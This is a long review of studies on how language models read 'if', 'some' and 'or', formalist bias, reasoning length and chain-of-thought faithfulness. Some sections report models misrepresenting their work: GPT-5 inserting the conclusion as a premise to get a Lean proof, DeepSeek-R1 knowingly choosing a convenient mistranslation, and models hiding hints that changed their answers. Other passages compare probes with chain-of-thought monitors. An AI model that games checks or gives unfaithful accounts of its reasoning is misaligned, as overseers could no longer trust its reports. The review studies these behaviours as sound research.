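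Two of the reasoning models have an ordinary counterpart built from the same base model. Across the six patterns, the reasoning version of Olmo 3.1 gave the everyday answer 31% of the time, and the ordinary version 46%. For Qwen3, the figures were 28% and 59%. Ozeki and colleagues suggest that reasoning training specializes models in formal argument. The two models in each pair may also differ in other ways, so experiments that vary the length of a single model's reasoning, as certain studies of "some" and "or" have done, test the effect of reasoning more directly.

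### Measuring formalist bias

Ozeki and colleagues define their "formalist bias" score as the share of formal answers minus the share of everyday answers on questions where the two standards disagree.

There are 120 such questions, 20 for each of six patterns. Without special instructions, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b gave the formal answer to 83.9% of them, the everyday answer to 8.9% and "undetermined" to the remaining 7.2%, averaged over three runs. Its formalist bias is therefore 0.839 − 0.089 = 0.750.

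An answer of "undetermined" counts toward neither the formal nor the everyday share, which causes a problem like the one with "cannot tell". In one question, an athlete is allowed to wear compression gear, and the model has to say whether it follows that the athlete is allowed not to wear it. Qwen3's ordinary version reasoned that the premise doesn't settle this, which is the formal view, but its answer didn't count as formal because it was "undetermined" instead of "no". The ordinary version of Olmo answered "undetermined" to 44% of the 120 questions when it wrote no reasoning. Its score of −0.14 looks like a slight preference for everyday judgment, but with so many answers uncounted, it could actually prefer formal logic.

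Formalist bias also provides little evidence about how models read "if", because only one of the six patterns contains a conditional. The study leaves out affirming the consequent (AC) and denying the antecedent (DA), the arguments that would reveal an "if and only if" reading.

### How far instructions move the models

A model that reads literally by default may still be able to read as people do when asked. Ozeki and colleagues gave models three different instructions: to answer with what people "would naturally infer", to use strict formal logic, or to decide which standard was more appropriate. The table shows the formalist bias under each instruction, from +1 (always formal) to −1 (always everyday). The first four models listed are the reasoning models.

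| Model | No instruction | Everyday | Formal | Model decides |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| gpt-oss-20b | 0.62 | −0.04 | 0.99 | 0.60 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 0.75 | −0.01 | 0.97 | 0.40 |
| Olmo 3.1, reasoning | 0.36 | −0.50 | 0.86 | −0.48 |
| Qwen3, reasoning | 0.45 | −0.52 | 0.99 | 0.22 |
| Llama 3.3 | −0.41 | −0.51 | −0.13 | −0.30 |
| Olmo 3.1, ordinary | −0.12 | −0.37 | 0.84 | −0.03 |
| Qwen3, ordinary | −0.27 | −0.65 | 0.95 | −0.25 |

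Ozeki and colleagues conclude that instructions give only limited control, because no model came close to −1 when asked for everyday judgment. But every reasoning model moved at least 0.66 towards everyday judgment, further than any of them moved towards formal logic when asked for that. They had less room to move towards formal logic. Two short sentences in the prompt changed the answers of Olmo's and Qwen's reasoning models from mostly formal to mostly everyday.

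We also don't know that people would score −1. Ozeki and colleagues had a language model generate most of the questions, and annotators with expertise in logic chose the best 20 for each pattern. The everyday answers come from the research literature, not from participants. If people gave the everyday answer 80% of the time and the formal one 20%, their score would be −0.6, and Qwen's ordinary version, at −0.65, would be close to it. The study can show that reasoning models lean further towards formal logic than ordinary ones, but without human data it can't show how far any of them is from people.

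When the models had to choose the standard themselves, Olmo's reasoning model shifted almost as far towards everyday judgment as it did when told to, while gpt-oss-20b barely shifted. Models that can follow either standard may therefore still differ in when they apply each one.

### When the antecedent has nothing to do with the consequent

"If Mark is wearing socks, then his TV will be working" sounds odd even if Mark's TV almost always works. People expect the antecedent to be relevant to the consequent, which the material conditional doesn't require. *If Probable, Then Acceptable?* (Orth, Mondorf and Plank, 2025) tests whether relevance also affects how models judge conditionals.

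They used 144 conditionals about 12 everyday situations, along with human ratings that Niels Skovgaard-Olsen and colleagues had published in 2016. In one situation, Nicole has sensitive skin and wants a tan. The antecedent can support the consequent ("If Nicole sunbathes on the beach, then she will get sunburned"), undermine it (if she sunbathes, her skin will stay pale) or be unrelated to it (if she knows what a computer is, she will get sunburned). Models rated how probable and how acceptable each conditional was. The table gives the average of both ratings on a scale from 0 to 100, converted from the centered scores in the paper.

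| Average rating | Supporting | Undermining | Unrelated |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| People | 69 | 24 | 25 |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion parameters | 51 | 23 | 13 |
| Llama 3.1, 70 billion | 54 | 23 | 24 |
| Qwen 2.5, 7 billion | 56 | 26 | 28 |
| Qwen 2.5, 72 billion | 66 | 29 | 23 |

On these averages, the larger model in each family is closer to people overall. But conditionals with supporting antecedents are usually also more probable, so a model could get the averages roughly right by judging probability alone. To separate support from probability, Orth and colleagues also asked each model how likely the consequent was if the antecedent was true. They then estimated how much a supporting antecedent, compared with an unrelated one, raised the rating of a conditional with middling probability. The rise was 30 points for the small Llama model and 1 point for the large one. In the Qwen family,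 it was 26 points for the small model and 30 for the large one.

The large Llama model's average ratings were closer to people's, but relevance barely affected its ratings. The effect of relevance also depended on the prompt. When Orth and colleagues added three solved examples, the large Llama model's ratings rose by 19 points with relevance. People's ratings also increased most steeply with probability when the antecedent supported the consequent. Without examples, both small models showed this pattern and neither large one clearly did.

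The models are from 2024 and only two families, and some of the conditionals had ratings from as few as three people. Still, the results show that we can reach opposite conclusions about how close models are to people depending on whether we compare average ratings or the factors that affect the ratings.

### What a conditional takes for granted

Conditionals can also convey things that the speaker never states. Someone who says "If John flies to London, his sister will pick him up" takes for granted that John has a sister, which linguists call a presupposition. It is less clear whether "If Jack is a scuba diver, he will bring his wetsuit" presupposes that Jack has a wetsuit, because he may own one only if he dives.

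Azin, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Presupposition and Reasoning in Conditionals*, asked 120 people and four models to rate from 0 to 7 how likely such presuppositions were for 90 conditionals. The ratings of the two small models, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, correlated somewhat with people's (rank correlations between 0.21 and 0.38), while GPT-5's showed no significant correlation. However, GPT-5's ratings were on average about as far from people's as Qwen's (1.34 and 1.32 points), and Llama's were closest at 1.14.

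GPT-5 rated the wetsuit 6 whether the sentence began "If Jack is a scuba diver" or "If Sara likes coffee". Azin and colleagues infer that it relied on the words "his" and "her" and ignored whether the antecedent was relevant. But according to the theory behind the study, liking coffee has no bearing on owning a wetsuit, so a listener should conclude that Sara simply has one, while the diver sentence supports only the weaker conclusion that Jack has one if he dives. The theory therefore predicts higher ratings when the antecedent is irrelevant. GPT-5's and Gemini 2.5 Flash's average ratings were higher in that case, while people's were lower. People may have been judging how plausible it was that someone owned a wetsuit, while the stronger models may have been judging what the speaker was taking for granted.

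The models' explanations fit this interpretation. Another language model checked them against criteria based on linguistic theory. Explanations from GPT-5 and Gemini met just over 60% of the criteria, compared with about 40% for those from the small models. Azin and colleagues caution that the larger models may only be better at putting reasons into words.

### Do more capable models read more like people?

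Many of the strongest models in the lawn and pizza study kept to the truth table, which suggests that greater capability does not bring more human-like reading. GPT-4o did too, while the smaller GPT-4o-mini gave the "if and only if" answers, which at least match people's on the lawn type. Among OpenAI's gpt-oss models, the larger one has the stronger formalist bias.

More capable models don't always read less like people, either. In Orth and colleagues' study, the large Qwen model's average ratings were the most humanlike. In *Evaluating Pragmatic Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Cho (2026) used 60 pairs of weaker and stronger words to test whether small models infer "The movie is not excellent" from "The movie is good". When asked directly, larger Flan-T5 models generally drew this enriched conclusion more often, but larger Qwen2 models did not do so consistently.

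Cho's results depended heavily on how the models were asked. Qwen2 models rarely favored the enriched sentence when Cho compared the probabilities they gave to the two sentences, but in many cases they chose it nearly every time when asked to pick between two numbered options. But the enriched sentence was always option 1, so a model biased toward option 1 would have scored just as well.

None of these studies compares models that differ only in capability. Most of the recent models have had extensive training after learning to predict text, and this may affect their default reading more than their size does. Most of the larger models of 2022 had little or no such training, so the results don't refute the idea that those models gave wrong answers because they imitated people more closely. But the results do count against assuming that imitation increases steadily with scale.

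They are also compatible with Richardson and colleagues' finding that human-like fallacies make up a larger share of stronger models' errors. That study looked at conclusions that don't follow from the premises, whereas a model that answers "cannot tell" about Paul's 50 euros differs from most people without making a logical error.

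## Extra thinking and the faithfulness of written reasoning

Reasoning models follow textbook logic more closely than ordinary models. To test whether the reasoning itself causes this, researchers have varied how long a single model reasons. A model's written reasoning could also show how it interprets "if", but only if that reasoning is faithful, a term researchers use in two senses.

### Two senses of "faithful"

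Premise faithfulness means answering from the given premises without silently adding others. Explanation faithfulness means the written reasoning shows what produced the answer.

Suppose a prompt states that if Mary was at the wedding, then Sue was, and that Sue was there. The model treats "if" as "if and only if" and writes that Sue was there, so Mary was there too. This derivation is valid only with the extra premise that if Sue was there, Mary was. The model added that premise without saying so, so the answer isn't premise-faithful. But the reasoning is still explanation-faithful if the model did reach its answer by inferring Mary's presence from Sue's, as it may have.

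A written proof can also be flawless and still misrepresent how the model reached its answer. A model that answers "Yes" to most logic questions could get a modus tollens question right because of that bias, then write a valid proof that adds no premises.

A computer-checked proof can still rest on a premise that the original problem didn't include. In *Do LLMs Game Formalization?*, Kim, Poiroux and Bosselut (2026) had GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1 translate 303 logic problems from English into Lean, a language in which a computer can check proofs. Lean checks that the conclusion follows from the translated premises, but it can't check that the translation matches the English. If a model translated "if p, then q" as "p if and only if q", Lean would accept an inference from q to p, which is affirming the consequent (AC) in the original problem.

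Kim and colleagues found no sign that the models systematically distorted the premises to get a proof when writing the translation and the proof together. This held even when the prompt told the models which answer to prove and hinted that a literal translation might not be enough. The models usually reported failure instead.

The results were worse when the models had to finish the translation first and then prove the conclusion without changing the translation. GPT-5 added its own premises in 107 cases across 909 runs. In more than half of those cases, the added premise was the conclusion itself.

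DeepSeek-R1 almost never did this, but it sometimes mistranslated a premise, which is harder to detect because the proof then matches the translation. In one problem, a premise was about winning at a place and the conclusion was about winning at an event held there. DeepSeek-R1 wrote in its reasoning that reading the premise as about the event would make the proof trivial. It used that reading anyway and answered "True". Its reasoning seems to show how it got the answer, but the answer doesn't follow from the original premises.

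*Missing Premise exacerbates Overthinking* (2025) gave reasoning models questions that lacked a premise needed to answer them. Most of the models suspected early in their reasoning that a question had no solution, but they rarely declined to answer.

### Thinking time and the meaning of "some" and "or"

Kou and colleagues tested whether longer reasoning changes how a model interprets logical words. They varied only how much each model reasoned, keeping its parameters fixed. In a typical question, a speaker says "Some teenagers criticize Guy", and the model must say whether it would conclude that the speaker believes "Not all teenagers criticize Guy". "Yes" reflects the enriched reading of "some", and "No" the literal one.

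Research on people suggests two opposite predictions about extra thinking. It should produce more enriched readings if enriching a sentence takes effort, but fewer if the enriched reading comes first and people cancel it when they check the literal meaning. Psychologists disagree in a similar way about "if" and "if and only if".

The table shows how much the share of enriched answers changed, in percentage points, between the least and the most thinking.

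| Model | Thinking compared | "Some" | "Or" |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3-8B | Off and unrestricted | −28.2 | −36.4 |
| Qwen3-32B | Off and unrestricted | −51.3 | −46.5 |
| gpt-oss-20b | Low and high effort | −30.8 | −24.7 |
| GPT-5 | Minimal and high effort | −20.6 | −18.8 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | Off and on | +8.9 | +1.9 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | Off and on | +16.9 | +4.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Off and a large budget | +21.2 | +10.6 |

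Thinking made 30 of the 40 open models, and GPT-5, interpret "some", "or" or both more literally. Four open models became less literal, five showed no reliable change, and one became more literal only when the options were "Yes" and "No". The increases for "or" in the last three rows of the table are too small to be statistically reliable.

A little thinking had the opposite effect from a lot. Compared with no thinking, Qwen3-8B's enriched readings of "some" rose by 37.2 points when it had to stop thinking after 128 tokens, rose by 5.1 points with 512 tokens, and fell by 21.8 points with 1,024 tokens. A comparison of thinking with no thinking can therefore show an increase or a decrease, depending on how much thinking the tester allows.

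Thinking didn't make models more literal in every respect. Qwen3-8B got better at understanding indirect answers and figures of speech, and larger Qwen3 models became slightly more likely to interpret "good" as "not excellent".

If thinking longer made a model more likely to answer "No", its answers would also look more literal, because the literal answer is "No". Kou and colleagues checked this by rewording the question so that "No" became the enriched answer. Thinking then made Qwen3-8B's answers 22.7 points more enriched, so a bias towards "No" probably explains part of its original result.

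They also tried a version with three options, none labelled "Yes" or "No", so that a bias towards either label couldn't affect the results. Even then, 21 of 24 models became more literal on at least one of the two words. But this version asked whether the second sentence "follows" from the first, which sounds more like a logic exercise than a question about what a speaker believes.

The same checks help explain the Claude result. Claude Sonnet 4.6 also answered "Yes" more often when the question left out the speaker's sentence, and its answers became more literal with three options. DeepSeek-V4 answered only the yes/no version, so we can't tell whether its interpretation of the sentences differed or it just answered "Yes" more often.

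Several predictions that Kou and colleagues had registered before the main runs failed or held only in part:

- They had a prediction that thinking would make small models more literal and large ones less so, but no such pattern appeared.
- They expected the literal habit to start when developers train models by reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. In OLMo 3 it appeared earlier, when the model trained on examples of written reasoning, and in Tülu 3 it appeared during training on preferences between answers.
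- They expected words such as "technically" to come just before a model switched to the literal reading. Such words preceded the change in only about a fifth of the Qwen3-8B traces that changed.
- They expected thinking to make Qwen3 models more literal. This held for "some" and "or" taken separately, but on a broader set of items the 14-billion-parameter model barely changed, so they count the prediction as only partly supported.

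The study did not test "if". If thinking affects "if" as it does "some" and "or", longer reasoning should make models less likely to read "if" as "if and only if", and so less likely to accept AC and denying the antecedent (DA). It should make no difference to modus tollens, which is valid on both readings. But we can't assume that "if" follows this pattern. Thinking didn't consistently have the same effect on words such as "may" and "must", and in one OLMo 3 model it made their readings about 30 points more enriched.

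### When longer reasoning lowers accuracy

Reading "some" literally isn't wrong, so Kou and colleagues' results don't show that thinking makes models less accurate. Gema and colleagues looked for tasks where it does. They call this pattern inverse scaling in test-time compute, where test-time compute is the computation a model uses while answering.

In one task, the model reads a sentence such as "You have an apple and an orange", along with irrelevant probabilities or computer code, and must say how many fruits there are. The answer is always two. Claude Opus 4 was nearly always right without extended reasoning, but its accuracy fell to 85–90% when it reasoned for longer about questions surrounded by irrelevant probabilities. In its written reasoning, it considered the simple answer and then returned to the irrelevant details.

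In another task, models predicted students' grades from their habits. When Claude Opus 4 reasoned longer, it gave less weight to hours of study, the best predictor, and more to sleep and stress. Adding examples of real students and their grades largely fixed this.

The only new task that tests deduction uses grid puzzles, in which clues determine, for example, where each person sits and what job they do. Gema and colleagues let each model attempt the same puzzle five times, and the longer attempts were less accurate than the shorter ones for Claude Opus 4, o3 and DeepSeek-R1. Length may not have caused the errors, since a model that has already gone wrong may write more while trying to recover. When the researchers set the amount of reasoning themselves, results were mixed, and some models improved with more reasoning. The evidence that longer reasoning harms deduction is weaker than the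 evidence that it makes models easier to distract.

Most scores on the Inverse Scaling Prize tasks stayed level or rose with longer reasoning. Accuracy on modus tollens stayed near-perfect, so extra thinking evidently doesn't bring back the problem larger models had with that task in 2022.

### Forcing an answer from part of a trace

To find out when a reading changes, Kou and colleagues cut each trace at several points and made the model answer from what it had written so far. For Qwen3-8B and "some", 35.8% of answers were enriched when the trace was empty. This share rose to 52.0% after 128 tokens, then fell to 1.1% by the end. In about two-thirds of the traces, the model gave the enriched answer at one or more early cuts and the literal answer at the end. For Qwen3-32B, the share of enriched answers fell without rising first.

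This method shows which answer a model gives after a given text and how that answer changes as the text grows. With an empty trace, the result was almost the same as with thinking switched off (38.8%), so forcing an answer doesn't seem to distort the starting result much.

Forcing an answer from a partial trace doesn't show what the model would have answered without the interruption, or which reading it was using internally. Kou and colleagues describe the method as an intervention on the trace rather than a way of reading a hidden interpretation. In one of their examples, the question is whether "Some elephants are mammals" is a good way to describe the facts. The partial trace ends with the thought that the answer may be "No", but the forced answer is "Yes". After a cut, a model may also give no usable answer. This happened so often with Qwen3.5-9B that the researchers had to drop 1,163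 of its 1,800 traces for "some".

In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) compared forced answers with two other methods, a probe and a monitor, on DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss-120b. The probe was a small program trained to predict the final answer from the model's internal activity. The monitor was a second language model that read the partial trace and judged whether it had reached an answer. If the probe can predict the answer long before the monitor can, the model's internal state contains information that isn't yet in the text.

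The size of this gap depended on the type of question. On general knowledge questions, the probe and the forced answers were accurate almost from the start, while the monitor became accurate only after much more text. On graduate-level science questions, all three began near chance and improved together. The researchers measured the difference in how fast the probe's and the monitor's accuracy rose along the trace, with 0 meaning no difference.

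| Model | General knowledge | Graduate-level science |
| --- | --- | --- |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.417 | 0.012 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 0.435 | 0.227 |

Stopping when the probe was confident saved up to 80% of tokens on the easier questions and 30% on the harder ones, with similar accuracy. *Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later* (2026) also found that forced answers often stopped changing early, so much of the later text did not affect them.

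The rest of a trace can still be correct when the answer settles early. A person may see at once that a modus tollens conclusion follows and then write out a correct proof to check it, but the proof would be poor evidence of how they first got the answer. Plain modus tollens is easy for recent models, so their traces on it may often be like that proof, although neither study tested this.

### When the reasoning and the answer don't match

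Before reasoning models became common, Mondorf and Plank (2024) had two annotators check 300 written answers by hand for *Comparing Inferential Strategies of Humans and Large Language Models in Deductive Reasoning*. Five models each attempted 12 problems about colored marbles five times, writing out their reasoning. Half of the conclusions were valid, so guessing would have scored about 50%.

| Model | Correct answers (%) | Sound reasoning (%) |
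| --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 2, 7 billion parameters | 46.7 | 0.0 |
| Llama 2, 13 billion | 40.0 | 15.0 |
| Llama 2, 70 billion | 56.7 | 31.7 |
| Mistral-7B | 55.0 | 25.0 |
| Zephyr-7B | 45.0 | 25.0 |

"Sound" here means that the steps follow logically from the problem. At least 25% of the largest Llama model's answers must have been correct but reached through faulty reasoning, because that is the difference between its correctness and soundness scores. Across all 300 answers, the correlation between correctness and soundness was only 0.45. Some models also inferred "if not A, then not B" from "if A, then B", which is the inference behind DA. That step would be valid if "if" meant "if and only if", but we can't tell from the trace whether the model read the premise that way or made a mistake.

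The opposite mismatch, correct steps followed by a wrong answer, still occurred in a much stronger model. Rao, Rachuri and Vemuri (2026), in *Correct Chains, Wrong Answers*, gave models the truth table of a logical word and asked them to apply it several times in a row. One of the words was "if-then", defined as the material conditional, so its meaning was unambiguous. On 50 seven-step if-then problems, Claude Sonnet 4 made 15 mistakes. Each time, it correctly worked out "True" at the last step and then gave "False" as its answer.

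All its mistakes with the other logical words in this run were of the same kind. Rao and colleagues suggest that the model falls back on "False" when uncertainty builds up over a long chain. Telling the model to look up and write down the truth-table row at every step removed all the errors. The problem was specific to this model and length, since GPT-4o got every seven-step problem right and Claude did better again at eight steps. The result still matters for tests of deduction, because a tester who marked only the final answers would have concluded that Claude couldn't apply the truth table.

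Whether an answer is correct is a poor guide to whether the reasoning is faithful. *Reasoning in Two Dimensions* (2026) found no consistently clear link between its measures of unfaithfulness and whether the answers were correct.

### Do models mention what changed their answers?

Researchers most often test whether a model's explanations are faithful by asking a multiple-choice question with and without a hint, such as a remark that a professor favors one of the options. If the hint changes the answer, they check whether the explanation cites the hint as a reason, as a faithful one should.

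In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) ran this test on 12 open-weight reasoning models with 498 questions and six kinds of hint. Each model answered every question once without a hint and once with each kind, for a total of 41,832 runs. When a hint changed the answer, models acknowledged its influence at rates from 39.7% (ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash) to 89.9% (DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale). A model's family and training method predicted this rate better than its size did. Young cites earlier work that found rates of 25% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% for DeepSeek-R1.

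It also matters whether we read the models' thinking or their answers. A keyword search found mentions of the hint in about 87.5% of the thinking but only 28.6% of the answers shown to users.

These percentages are less exact than they look. Young reports that three ways of classifying the same 10,276 cases gave overall rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart. A model may also mention a hint without admitting its influence, for example by only comparing it with an answer it already has.

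*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that a trace can be faithful without mentioning the hint. For example, a hint might lead a model to think of a new argument that then produces the answer. The trace would leave out where the argument came from but correctly show how it led to the answer. *Thought Branches* (2025) tries to distinguish such cases by restarting the reasoning from different points to see where the hint begins to affect the answer.

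Models also write faulty steps without any planted hint. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) asked models, in separate conversations, to look for clearly illogical steps in their own earlier reasoning. Claude 3.7 Sonnet flagged a step in all 13 questions where people had confirmed such an error. The paper takes this as a sign that the strongest models are aware of their mistakes. But Claude also flagged 40 other questions, out of 69 in total, so it may just have flagged steps too readily.

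### When the reasoning doesn't explain how it reads "if"

Hint tests work because the researchers know what changed the answer. They don't know this when a model writes "Sue was there, so Mary was there", because they haven't planted a cause. The model may have read "if" as "if and only if", or, like some people, it may have followed a fixed strategy or relied on background knowledge, and it could have written the same sentence in each case.

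The omission doesn't prove unfaithfulness either, because people seldom explain how they read "if" when they reason. In some traces the reading is explicit, as when one of the Qwen models in Ozeki and colleagues' study rewrote "if P, then Q" as "not P or Q". That is better evidence than an omission, but we would still want to check that the model's other answers fit the reading it wrote down. The models in Young's study failed to acknowledge between about 10% and 60% of the hints that changed their answers, even though each hint was in the prompt. A reading of "if" isn't a separate item in the prompt, so models may mention it even less often, though none of these experiments measured that.

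If a trace doesn't state whether the model read "if" as "if and only if", we can't tell whether a model that affirms the consequent or denies the antecedent reasoned badly or started from that stronger premise. This doesn't matter for plain modus tollens, because the right answer is the same on both readings.

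## Whether the failures are errors, and how tests can tell

Someone who affirms the consequent may have made a faulty inference, misread "if", or made no mistake at all. In *Reasoning, Judgment, and Pragmatics*, Politzer counts a wrong answer as a reasoning error only if the person understood the premises and conclusion as the test's formal description assumes. If we apply this rule to language models, some answers that a test marks wrong may be reasonable.

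### The argument that the failures are reasonable

The defence of the models has four steps:

1. Their answers match an ordinary reading of the sentences.
2. That reading is rational in conversation.
3. The task does not exclude it.
4. Therefore their answers are not errors of reasoning.

Even if the first three steps are true, the fourth doesn't quite follow, because an answer can match a reading without coming from it. A model that answers "Yes" to every question gives the same answer as an "if and only if" reader for every conclusion that reader would accept, but its answers don't depend on that reading. The defence therefore also needs evidence that the reading produced the answers.

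### Testing the argument on modus tollens

For modus tollens (MT), the first step requires a reading on which "No" is right. Reading "if" as "if and only if" doesn't make "No" right, because MT is valid on that reading too. "No" is most defensible if the reader doubts the conditional, as anyone might who knows that John could own a cat.

Politzer's account of conditionals shows why doubt can be sensible. Someone who says "If anybody touches the exhibit, the alarm goes off" takes it for granted that the alarm works. If N stands for such normal conditions, the speaker really guarantees only that p and N together lead to q. When q turns out to be false, we can conclude only that p or N is false:

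$$(p \land N) \rightarrow q, \quad \neg q \;\;\Rightarrow\;\; \neg p \lor \neg N$$

If an alarm is supposed to sound when someone touches an exhibit, and it stays silent, either nobody touched the exhibit or the alarm is faulty. Politzer and Bourmaud gave people modus tollens (MT) arguments of this kind and told them that the equipment was fine, had some problems or was completely out of order. The worse the equipment's condition, the less people believed that nobody had touched the exhibit, with correlations between 0.48 and 0.71.

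However, a faulty alarm weakens modus ponens (MP) just as directly, since touching the exhibit no longer guarantees a noise. Doubt about the alarm can justify a model's answers on modus tollens (MT) only if the model is also reluctant to accept MP with the same content. The larger Mistral model in Wang and Shi's experiments accepted MP readily, so its answers on MT are errors on every reading considered so far.

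The second step is also weaker than it looks. Politzer argues that a speaker who asserts a conditional implies that the normal conditions hold, as far as they know, because otherwise the conditional would be of little use for drawing conclusions. Listeners therefore trust a conditional until they have a reason not to. If a friend told us "If John has a pet, then John has a dog", we would probably assume that the friend knew something about John, perhaps that he is allergic to cats.

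The third step is the strongest part of the defence. McKenzie and colleagues describe their prompt as asking whether the conclusion is valid "based on the statements", but the question doesn't contain those words, and the prompt has no instruction to assume that the statements are true.

Such an instruction can make a large difference. In an experiment by George that Politzer describes, people judged four MP arguments with debatable premises, such as "If a painter is talented, then his/her works are expensive". Of the people George asked to assume the premises, 60% accepted at least three of the four conclusions, compared with only 25% of those he reminded that the premises were uncertain.

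McKenzie and colleagues face a similar problem with another Prize task, which tells the model to end a sequence of letters "unexpectedly". They concede that the word is vague, but reply that people easily understand the task. They could say the same of modus tollens, where the crowd workers nearly always gave the official answer. This shows that people can find the intended reading, but not that the models of 2022 found it and then reasoned badly.

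"No" is the wrong answer to the Prize questions for any reader who accepts the premises, but we can't tell whether the models accepted them. A few modus ponens questions about the same pets and dogs would have helped to show whether they did.

### Affirming the consequent and denying the antecedent

The defence is stronger for affirming the consequent (AC) and denying the antecedent (DA). Both inferences are valid when "if" is read as "if and only if", and it is rational to read a promise that way. It is harder to justify reading an arbitrary conditional that way, though some people may do so.

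Politzer cites an experiment by Rumain, Connell and Braine (1983) in which one group read that if a box contained a dog, it also contained an orange. This group drew the AC and DA conclusions 70% of the time. Another group also read that if the box contained a tiger, it contained an orange, and drew those conclusions 30% of the time. Politzer thinks the tiger sentence cancelled the "only if" that people had read into the first sentence. If so, more than half of the apparent fallacies were valid inferences from a stronger premise.

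But the tiger sentence also gives people a counterexample. Someone who read "if" literally, but hadn't thought of another way for an orange to get into the box, would improve for that reason alone. A better test would have the speaker say "I don't mean that this is the only way", which withdraws the "only if" without supplying a particular counterexample. The remaining 30% also needs another explanation, at least among people who understood what the tiger sentence implied.

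Whether the task excludes the "if and only if" reading depends partly on who takes it. In a 1981 experiment, Politzer asked students which combinations of p and q a conditional allows. Arts students more often gave answers that fit "if and only if", while science students more often gave the literal ones, despite having no training in formal logic. Politzer thinks the science students were more inclined to treat the task as a formal game.

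People taking a test know that the examiner already has the answer, so they have to guess what kind of knowledge the examiner wants to see. A model given a prompt with no instructions is in much the same position. All three premises of the defence can therefore be true for AC and DA, but there is usually no evidence that the model used the reading that would excuse it.

### Does asking what follows fix the reading?

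An opponent can reply that the question settles how to read "if", because it asks what the stated premises guarantee. On this view, someone who adds "only if" is using an unstated premise, so affirming the consequent (AC) and denying the antecedent (DA) remain mistakes even if the conclusion follows from what the person had in mind.

Stanovich and West (2000), in *Individual differences in reasoning*, point out that if we excused every wrong answer by supposing that the person was answering a different question, no answer would ever count as bad reasoning. They conclude that we need standards for how people interpret a task as well as for what they infer. They quote Margolis, who agreed that people usually give a reasonable answer to some question, but argued that that question can be so different from the one asked that the misreading is itself a serious mistake.

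Stanovich and West use scores on the SAT, the American college admissions test, as evidence about which readings are reasonable. One of their examples is the Linda problem, which describes a politically active philosophy graduate. Most people rate "Linda is a bank teller and is active in the feminist movement" as more probable than "Linda is a bank teller", although the first can't be true unless the second is. A common defence is that people take "Linda is a bank teller" to mean that she is a bank teller and not a feminist. Among 150 students, the 121 who made this apparent mistake scored on average 82 points lower on the SAT than the 29 who didn't. Stanovich and West take this as support for the experimenters' reading.

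This evidence is weaker than it seems. Doing well on the SAT involves working out what an examiner wants, so high scorers may be better at guessing the intended reading, whether or not it is the more reasonable one. The pattern also reverses on some problems. When Stanovich and West asked how likely someone with a positive test is to have a rare disease, the students who relied heavily on the test result had higher SAT scores than those who gave the textbook answer, which accounts for the disease's rarity.

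The argument is even harder to apply to models, because developers train reasoning models heavily on mathematics and similar problems, where literal answers earn rewards. Several of the most capable models in the study by Morosi and colleagues followed the truth table, but that doesn't make it the best guide to what Mary meant about the lawn.

When Tversky and Kahneman reworded the second Linda sentence to make clear that she might or might not be a feminist, the error rate fell from 85% to 57%. Misreading the sentence seems to explain some of the errors, but most people still made the mistake when the wording ruled that misreading out.

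The opponent is right about prompts that tell the reader to assume the premises and ignore what a speaker might imply. A model that still accepts AC has made a mistake, either in following the instruction or in drawing the inference. The case for calling it a mistake is weaker when a prompt only quotes two ordinary sentences and asks what we can infer, because people routinely infer things from what speakers mean.

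### When to credit a model with a reading

If a model reads "if" as "if and only if", it should accept all four arguments, even when the names and subjects change. Asking the same question twice is not enough to test this. Stanovich and West note that someone who misunderstood a task would make the same mistake again, while a lapse of attention would not recur. But a model with a fixed preference for "Yes" would also repeat its mistakes.

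The reading of "if" should also change with the context. A model should be less likely to read it as "if and only if" when the speaker doesn't know all the alternatives. But many of the models in Morosi and colleagues' study used the same reading for promises and offers of pizza. We shouldn't expect models to switch readings completely, though, because people don't. In an unpublished experiment, Politzer had people interpret a radar operator's report that "some spots are large". About 75% of answers fitted "some but not all" when the operator was unhurried and certain, and about 50% did when she was rushed and unsure.

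A model should stop drawing an inference once the speaker cancels it. Suppose someone promises five dollars for mowing the lawn, then adds that cleaning the garage will also earn five dollars. The model should stop accepting affirming the consequent (AC) and denying the antecedent (DA) but continue to accept modus ponens (MP) and modus tollens (MT). If it accepts all four less often, the extra sentence has probably just made it more cautious.

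Finally, a model should be able to change its reading when asked. If it does, that is good evidence, but a failure to change is harder to interpret. Kou and colleagues asked Qwen3-8B whether sentences with "some" or "or" were adequate descriptions. With full thinking, it gave the expected answer 1.2% of the time, and an instruction suited to the task raised this to 3.5%. Taking the answer after the first 128 tokens of its reasoning raised it to 20.5%, so the model could reach the enriched reading more often than it did in response to the instruction.

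### What each kind of reader would answer

The table shows how several perfectly consistent readers would answer "Does the conclusion follow?" for each of the four arguments. The last column gives their scores on a test that has equal numbers of each argument and is marked by the literal reading.

| Reader | MP | MT | AC | DA | Score (%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reads "if" literally | Yes | Yes | No | No | 100 |
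| Reads "if and only if" | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | 50 |
| Doubts the conditional, neutral content | No | No | No | No | 50 |
| Doubts the conditional, pets and dogs | No | No | Yes | Yes | 0 |
| Always says "No" | No | No | No | No | 50 |
| Always says "Yes" | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | 50 |
| Reads literally but can't do MT | Yes | No | No | No | 75 |
| Reads "if and only if" but can't do MT | Yes | No | Yes | No | 50 |

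The doubting readers say "Yes" only if the conclusion is certain. In the pets and dogs example, they accept AC and DA because they know that every dog is a pet. The reader in the last row accepts AC but not DA, because DA still requires MT when "if" is read as "if and only if".

The MT column alone can't separate these readers. Three of the eight score 100% on the Prize questions, and the other five score 0%. Accuracy across all four arguments isn't much better, since five very different readers score 50%.

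The competence floor that Hasan and colleagues propose, the lower of a model's scores on "Yes" and "No" questions, doesn't distinguish a fixed answer from a different reading either. The floor is good for detecting fixed answers, since a model that always says "Yes" scores 0. But a model that reads "if" as "if and only if" also scores 0, because it gets every "No" question wrong.

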